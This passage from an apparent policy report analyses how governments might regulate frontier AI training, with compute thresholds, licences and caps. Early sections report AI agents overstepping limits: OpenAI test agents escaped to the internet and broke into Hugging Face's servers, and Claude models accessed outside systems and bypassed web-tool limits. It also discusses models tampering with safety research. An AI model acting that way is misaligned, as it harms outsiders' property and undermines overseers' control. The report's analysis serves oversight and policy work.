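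This does not show that a thief could have taken a company's best-guarded weights, which are not necessarily kept on its research network. But it does suggest that RAND's estimates of what attacks cost are out of date. Nevo and colleagues had teams of people in mind, and agents can now do some of the same work. OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents like these deliberately, and soon. If the work of ten professionals becomes cheap, defences that once stopped a $1 million attack will stop fewer attackers.

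### The break-in at Hugging Face

The same tests led to the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It had turned off the safeguards that normally keep models from hacking so that it could measure the most they could do. Some of the tasks were impossible as set. The agents got onto the internet, which was meant to be out of reach, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in to look for them.

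Two models took part. One was a test version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, while OpenAI sold a protected version of GPT-5.6 to the public. OpenAI first called the other model, which did most of the damage, a "pre-release" model, and press reports described it as awaiting release. A week later, the company said it was a research prototype it had never meant to release. A duty that begins at public release would therefore never have applied to it. A compute threshold may or may not have covered it.

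The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets, but the company was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and called in the police. The incident was serious and expensive for Hugging Face, but far from catastrophic.

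Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It published its account on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. On July 19 an internal alarm led OpenAI staff to files the agents had left, including Hugging Face credentials. On July 20 the two companies compared findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

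OpenAI had received earlier warnings. The technical report describes agents trying to reach the internet during training runs from May 8. By May 26 some had succeeded and an internal team had noticed. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty traced it to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after an outage, investigators found that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on July 7, but agents were on the public internet again a day later.

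The problem began during training, about two months before the break-in, and training may have made it worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in one run the agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets a task done, including methods that nobody intended. The prototype was in training while agents had this unintended access. OpenAI could repair its network in a few days, but those repairs did not remove behavior already trained into the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of the models derived from it.

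In August OpenAI announced a wider pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses, and expand its monitoring. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face "specifically". It had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules, which committed it to pausing development at that level.

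OpenAI resumed smaller training runs after the two-week pause. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), while it collected evidence that its safeguards worked and its models behaved as intended. A developer can evidently stop training for safety reasons even while racing competitors. But OpenAI stopped after the breach had already done harm, and it decided for itself when to resume.

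### Claude on other people's systems

Anthropic searched its own records and found similar cases. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company described four occasions on which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the connection was live. Claude therefore did not have to break out of a closed environment, as OpenAI's agents had.

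The search shows how long such harm can go unnoticed. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it discovered that it had missed a batch of transcripts. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is fairly reassuring about the number of incidents, but less so about how quickly a company would notice one.

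Government testers can run into the same trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour during its own cyber tests of Claude Mythos 5. The tests need a secure place even when the state runs them instead of the company.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated October 9, described a set of milder cases, some from ordinary work rather than tests. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access check, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic told the White House and each agency involved. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the four earlier incidents.

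That judgment is the company's own, and outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details at their request. However, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company took the matter seriously enough to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

According to the companies, no one was injured and no model copied itself out of their control. But the incidents show that unreleased models, including ones that may never be released, can already damage outsiders' property, and that the developer may be the last to find out. Whether the damage could be much greater depends on how capable the next unreleased models are, and the developers' own employees have the best information about that.

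### Work inside the company

Tests last for hours or days, while internal deployment can go on for months and gives a model access to code, data and other models that it would not normally have in a test. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes the danger as a model using its access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research. Without escaping, such a model could leave a flaw in the tests that its successor will face, and any harm would then appear in a different model.

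The room for this depends on how much work the models do. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on AI-led research, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It wants other laboratories to do the same. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, and it did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

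Anthropic got these numbers by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into several hundred types. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each type, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grade. A model may be a poor judge of its own share of the work, and the 26% figure measures the share of tasks, not of value. Still, an error in the method could explain the rise from under 1% only if the error changed a great deal in six months.

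Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or over 20,000 in total. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. People read roughly the fifty most urgent. Software does the rest of the checking, and much of that software is presumably also AI.

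METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out how far all this speeds up progress. They interviewed staff about fifteen times, studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount, and took no payment. On clearly specified tasks, they concluded, Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details behind that estimate:

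| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, a very uncertain guess |

If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. The 1.4 figure is a reason for caution. METR says it could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

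Evidence from programming supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code as before, though this does not mean they do eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard economic models and found with each that a researcher's total output had more than doubled, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

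Readers can't check the most important part of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public with benchmark figures that range from 1.1 to 2.9 and METR's word that the hidden evidence is more informative.

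In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, says she thinks it already has. Either Anthropic or Cotra could be right, because the estimate is about two, with a wide range around it.

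Faster AI research could bring better medicines sooner, but it also means that government testers may see models that are further out of date. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it. If research moves twice as fast as before, seven months bring as much progress as fourteen once did, so a model that reaches a tester after that delay may be well behind what the company uses every day. Released models can also hide the acceleration. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at them could argue that there had been a single jump, with Mythos, and no lasting acceleration, but the internal models rule that out.

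### Whether better security is enough

A sceptic can accept all of this and still see no reason to restrict training. On this view, the incidents were failures of security and supervision that engineers know how to fix. Someone misconfigured Anthropic's tests. OpenAI staff on duty saw an alarm in June and let the test continue. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but the company had turned them off.

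The repairs also seem much less disruptive than cancelling a frontier model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. OpenAI's main pause lasted two weeks. In the earlier illustration, too, securing the weights and testing later did much better than blocking the run.

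This is a strong argument against banning training, but a much weaker one for waiting until a model exists. The most damaging model in the Hugging Face case learned some of its behaviour in a badly supervised training environment, and fixing the environment afterwards did not fix the model. Improving security after a theft does not recover the stolen weights. If a company starts monitoring a model only after deploying it internally, the monitoring can't establish that the code the model has already written is safe. These measures work, but they have to be in place before there are weights to steal or a model that can misbehave. OpenAI seems to have reached the same conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is introducing security and alignment safeguards earlier in development.

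The sceptic and the advocate of early action can then both support making security a condition of training. They disagree about models that nobody can yet secure. If a model would be valuable enough for a powerful state to make stealing it a top priority, the developer needs RAND's fifth level of security, which no developer could reach in 2024. Requiring that level amounts to a ban on training such a model until a developer can reach it. Someone who thinks the next model will be that dangerous should want the delay, while someone who expects another useful but manageable product will think the third or fourth level is enough.

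## What can be required before training begins

Before training starts, a government can require a developer to protect the weights, give notice of the run, submit a written argument that the run is safe, or get a licence. It can also make cloud companies check who is renting their chips, cap the compute, or forbid the training altogether.

Officials have much the same information whichever measure they choose. They can find out how much compute the developer plans to use, where the chips are, how it will guard the weights and how its existing models did in tests. The developer can also train small models first and extrapolate from their pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But this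 forecast doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and it doesn't show whether the finished model will be able to break into a hospital's network.

The measures differ in who has to act, what the government can stop, and how much they burden a project that would have done no harm.

| Measure | Who must act | What the state can stop | Cost to a harmless project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned run | The developer | Nothing, if the developer reports | A little staff time |
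| Customer checks and records | The cloud company | Rentals by customers who hide who they are or what they are doing | A form, and some privacy |
| Security conditions | The developer and its data centre | A run on badly protected machines | Possibly months of work, and slower research afterwards |
| Risk assessment or safety case | The developer, perhaps with outside assessors | A run without an adequate document | Expert time, plus any wait for a review |
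| Licence | The developer and the licensing office | Any run that officials don't approve | A wait, and the risk of a wrong refusal |
| Compute cap | Developers, cloud companies and inspectors | Any run above the cap, whatever its purpose | Everything the extra compute would have achieved |
| Ban | Everyone who does the forbidden work | All of that work | The whole project |

### Notice and customer checks

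The United States had a notice rule for about fifteen months. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to demand information from AI companies. A company had to report any training above 10^26 operations, the results of adversarial tests, its defences against intruders, and who held the model's weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second.

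A training run can easily fall below such thresholds, as the imagined 500-billion-parameter model does. Its pretraining takes 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP before rounding, 1% below the threshold for training runs. The 20,000 chips used have a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a fifth of the threshold for clusters. The company would have had nothing to report unless reinforcement learning pushed the total above 10^26 FLOP.

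The order gave officials no power to refuse a training run, but it let them prepare for one. Previously, as Haydn Belfield points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, governments learned of a new model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Notice depends on the developer's honesty, but cloud companies can provide a check. The order told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models, and the department published a draft rule in January 2024. Belfield would add regular reports from the largest data centres. An auditor could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. The test would show whether the chip is in use without revealing the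 customer's data or code. The government could halt a run if the developer had failed to give notice.

### Security conditions and California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required much more than notice. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, write a safety and security protocol, make senior staff responsible for the protocol, and publish a redacted copy. Operators of very large clusters would have had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train such a model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to switch off the customer's machines.

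But the bill did not require officials to approve anything in advance. The developer did not have to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable disasters until the model existed, but had to do so before using or releasing it. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. Although the duties started early, much of the enforcement would have come late, because the main fines were reserved for violations that had done harm or posed an imminent threat.

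Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection was to which models the bill covered, so it is a weak argument against securing the weights of a model that does need protection.

Security conditions can be expensive even for a harmless project, since staff have to work on restricted machines and the developer may have to rebuild part of its network before training starts. Developers would spend some of this money without regulation, because they have their own reasons to protect a frontier model from theft. Belfield would first have developers describe their security to the government, then tighten the requirements as models become more dangerous, with help from intelligence agencies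 at the highest levels.

### Safety cases and licences

After notice, the next step Belfield proposes is a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe. It would cover the model's likely abilities and risks, the security around it, and the developer's plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on it or write the assessment themselves. Belfield thinks this would add little to a developer's burden, because companies already plan such runs carefully. That seems optimistic, because a document that a regulator might reject and a hostile lawyer might later read takes more work to write than a memo for a company's own managers.

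Belfield compares the last step, approval in advance, to the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Under the proposal, companies that refused to take part would lose the right to assemble large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield was writing in September 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was still in force, and treated its notification requirement as the starting point. To follow the same path now, the United States would first have to restore or replace that requirement.

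Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something close to a licence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes his proposal that companies complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model, and that the government be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk. Under this veto, unlike a licence, a run can start unless officials object, so a slow review would not delay it.

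Other proposals would require permission at deployment instead. One U.S. Senate bill would not restrict training, but it would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system until they had met their duties to a federal evaluation programme. Fines would start at $1 million a day.

A licensing office also has to decide how much risk is too much. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes that even well-regulated American companies trying to stay ahead of China would run about a 40% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Spread over three companies and the length of the transition, that is roughly 1% per company per month. America's aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The 40% is only an example, but the comparison shows how far apart two reasonable-sounding licensing standards could be. An office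 that believed those estimates and used anything like the aviation standard would approve no frontier runs.

### Caps and bans

Under a compute cap, officials don't have to make that judgment, because the cap prohibits every run above a certain size. The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

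These limits are very low. At the chip prices used for the hypothetical model, a training run at 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.25 million and one at 10^22 about $12,500. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, used roughly four and five times as much training compute as the upper limit. Even the 600-million-parameter model among the European Commission's examples would have needed approval.

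To make the limits enforceable, the coalition would track down existing AI chips and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40% of their theoretical peak, sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone secretly running a cluster of the permitted size could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the ban.

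A fixed compute cap becomes weaker every year as training algorithms improve. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training algorithms, which is much harder to police than a data centre. Their agreement would let existing models stay in use, but they acknowledge that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian power.

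OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting perplexity instead. If a model gives the i-th word fragment in a test text the probability p_i, its loss over N fragments is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a compute cap, this limit would take account of better pretraining algorithms.

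Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a capable model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some fragments in the test text a probability of zero. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support the limit as a start, but they warn that reinforcement learning on existing models might be enough to produce an AI that surpasses human AI researchers.

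A cap can also apply to a whole company. The AI Futures Project proposes that frontier developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Enforcing this cap requires a definition of the work that makes models more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather have a definition that includes some harmless work than one that lets a company avoid the cap by relabeling its capabilities work.

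In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligent system. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment once the pause ended, and considers the bill unlikely to pass Congress.

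The summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do, including matching human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Nobody can test for that before training, so the permanent ban would be hard to apply to a planned system, and oversight at that stage would depend mostly on the temporary pause. The definition might also cover models already on sale. OpenAI's president said that Astra, which the company released on the day Sanders announced the ban, might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders has also proposed intervening earlier, with a moratorium on building AI data centres.

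### Anthropic's six-week delay

A developer can impose conditions on itself. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure its weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its makers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

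Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. On that estimate, postponing them by one day requires delaying the training run by two to three weeks.

The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one run and not its research. Its staff and its AI agents can go on testing ideas, improving algorithms and training existing models with reinforcement learning. They do this with the current model instead of the next one, so the company loses only the extra speed that the next model would have given them. Suppose the new model would make research r times as fast. A delay of T days then sets research back by

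T × (1 − 1/r)

days. If r is 1.06, a delay of 42 days costs about 2.4 days. If r is 1.5, it costs 14. This is much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, and the value of r is invented, but it shows why a long delay to a single run can have a small effect. Some of the lost time also comes back, because the run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers learned in the meantime.

The calculation assumes that the dangerous abilities first appear in a model later than the delayed one. If the delayed model were the first to have them, they could appear most of the six weeks later, unless a rival developed them sooner.

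A shorter wait can do more if the developer repeats it. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by a total of 37 days. The wait applies to a finished model, so it is deployment-stage oversight.

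A delay of two or three days does little to slow AI down, but Anthropic said its aim was mainly better protection. If the new defences work, they will protect the model from the moment its first copy is saved.

Outsiders can't easily tell what Anthropic did during its pretraining pause. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. After the pauses of August 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not ad hoc decisions to slow down. A legal duty could provide that verification and would also bind companies that don't slow down voluntarily.

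### Judging a plan

Many people doubt that a regulator can sensibly judge a model that does not yet exist. Officials may approve a training run based on a forecast that turns out to be badly wrong, and if they refuse one, they will never find out whether they were right.

This is a serious problem for a licence that depends on how dangerous the model will be, but much less of one for the milder measures. An inspector can check whether a developer has restricted access to its servers, or has a working shutdown procedure, without knowing what the model will be able to do. A safety case falls in between. The developer can't prove that the model will be harmless, but it can set out its plan in case the model turns out more capable than expected, and assessors can judge whether that plan is credible.

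Lifland concedes that officials can't avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland would still give the government the power to block training, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. That is a fair argument for holding the power in reserve, but a weaker one for requiring approval before every frontier run.

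### Rivals abroad

If the United States stops a training run, a Chinese company may train a similar model anyway. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American work halted, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms discovered in America.

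Either figure leaves plenty of time for notice, customer checks and a few weeks of security work. Racing may not protect the lead, since a rival state could steal the model from a developer with weak security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the United States has other ways to slow China down.

The dispute over longer delays is mostly about how much time safety research needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, now that models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. He opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland expects to need many years, far more than America's lead allows, and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China. Domestic law can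 do a good deal to bring about the delay Amodei favors, but one as long as Lifland expects to need requires an international agreement. Scher and colleagues think even an agreement between the two leading powers would last only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

### Paperwork and politics

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to slow AI development. As The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) noted, critics quickly raised concerns about regulatory capture, in which established companies welcome rules that they can afford and smaller competitors can't.

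The burden of a pre-training requirement depends on the compute threshold. Suppose a safety case costs $1 million. That adds less than 1% to the cost of the hypothetical $125 million run, and Belfield observes that only a few companies carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year. But it adds about 80% to the cost of a run just below 10^24 FLOP, and is 80 times the cost of a run at 10^22. If a government applied the requirement at the limits Scher and colleagues propose, a rule that makes sense for OpenAI could therefore put small developers out of business. Scher and colleagues could reply that small runs should get a shorter form, but somebody would still have to write and review it.

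Approval can also become political. An official who dislikes a company can reject its safety case as unconvincing, and nobody can easily prove bias. Companies can also put pressure on the assessors. The AI Futures Project considers this a weakness of safety cases and thinks limits on compute are harder to abuse, because they apply to every frontier company and a secret exemption would be easier to expose. However, a compute limit requires officials to stop a safe run above it and ignore a dangerous one below it.

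Politics can also influence oversight when there is no licensing law. The United States had no such law in June 2026, when its government forced two of Anthropic's models offline. A law that set deadlines, required written reasons and let developers appeal would have given officials less freedom.

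## How well training compute predicts danger

Most of the duties that governments have attached to planned training start at a compute threshold. These duties are useful only if the models above the threshold are mostly the ones that deserve attention, which a law can fail to ensure even if it includes deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal.

Statisticians would call a compute threshold a classifier because it sorts models into two groups using one measurement. A false negative is a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and a false positive is a harmless one that falls above it. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives and more false positives. To get fewer of both, a regulator needs a measurement that tracks danger more closely.

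Suppose developers train 100 large models in a year, ten of which are dangerous, and a regulator is choosing between two thresholds:

| Threshold | Dangerous models above it | Dangerous models below it | Harmless models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 2 | 22 |
| Low | 10 | 0 | 60 |

The low threshold brings in two more dangerous models and 38 more harmless ones. If V is the benefit of scrutinising a dangerous model and c is what the duty costs a harmless project, the low threshold is better when

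2V > 38c

which means that V has to be more than 19 times c. For a notice that takes $10,000 of staff time, scrutinising a dangerous model has to be worth more than $190,000, which it surely is. For a $1 million safety case, it has to be worth more than $19 million. For a ban on projects worth $100 million each, the figure is $1.9 billion. The same threshold can therefore be sensible for a notice and far too low for a ban.

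### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler account for this difference in their case for compute thresholds. They want officials to use compute to choose which models to examine, but to use something else to decide what happens to those models.

For the first job, they argue, no other measurement has the same combination of advantages as compute. It correlates with ability, because models trained with more compute predict text better, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable. A developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training, and a cloud company can check the figure. Using less compute to stay below a threshold generally produces a weaker model, which also serves the regulator's aim. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold exempts developers who could not afford much paperwork.

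Other measurements are more directly related to danger, but they can only be made later or are harder to make. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists or count its users before release. "Effective compute", which adjusts raw training compute for better algorithms, would require regulators to agree on how much better the algorithms are.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for danger. They would use a compute threshold mainly to keep regulators informed and to make companies spend enough on understanding their own models. A threshold could also trigger precautions, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Tests of the finished model would determine which safeguards it needs. Most AI rules would not depend on compute, which makes sense because a program that screens job applicants can discriminate however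 little compute was used to train it.

If compute is only the first of two filters, false positives are a fairly minor problem, because later tests can clear a harmless model. False negatives are more serious, because a dangerous model below the threshold may never reach those tests. A threshold should therefore be judged mainly by how many dangerous models fall below it.

### Hooker's objection

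The computer scientist Sara Hooker thought a compute threshold would miss too many dangerous models. Her 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number in a law. No policy had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over any other figure. Researchers also had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale.

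Much of Hooker's evidence comes from small models that outperform large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has about 22 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the number of large models that scored below the best small ones grew over time. Hooker credits better data and training methods.

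These comparisons are less damaging to compute thresholds than they look, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. By the formula C = 6ND, where N is parameters and D is tokens, that is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama, the better model, but used only about five times as much compute. A threshold between those two figures would still cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one.

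Hooker also objected that the thresholds ignored harm from existing models. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, and both problems appear far below 10^25 FLOP. When she wrote, no model in use met the American threshold. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They intend thresholds to identify models that might cause large-scale harm, and other laws can deal with toxic text. Their reply reasonably answers this objection but doesn't address the instability.

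Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a fixed percentile of new models, combined with an index of several performance measures. The threshold would keep up with the industry, but it would cover the same share of models however many of them were dangerous. The index would probably predict danger better than compute does, but it could not trigger a duty before training because a regulator can't measure the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet.

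Hooker adds that loosely written counting rules leave loopholes, and regulators should expect some developers to use them.

### Three reasons the link has weakened

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of a model's compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a stronger model. In 2025, Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team described three ways this had changed.

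How much a given amount of compute improves a model now depends heavily on how it is used. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Its o1 model, set to think for a long time before answering, scored 77%. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o additional reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems step by step. Epoch AI also thinks this training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. OpenAI has not disclosed either point. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pretraining would hardly have changed the scores.

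A better-documented case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition when its reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, so a regulator who tracked total training compute would have seen it rise by about 20% and could hardly have inferred from that a sevenfold rise in the score.

Compute for reasoning training was also growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If that pace continued, reasoning training would soon use most of a developer's budget. A compute total that includes it, as the European Commission's does, should then become somewhat more informative again, but regulators would have to reassess how a given total relates to ability.

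The second change is that developers improve models with compute that the official totals often leave out. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% as much compute to train. Meta used a very large model called Behemoth as the teacher for its smaller Llama 4 models. Counting only the student's training leaves out most of the compute that produced its abilities.

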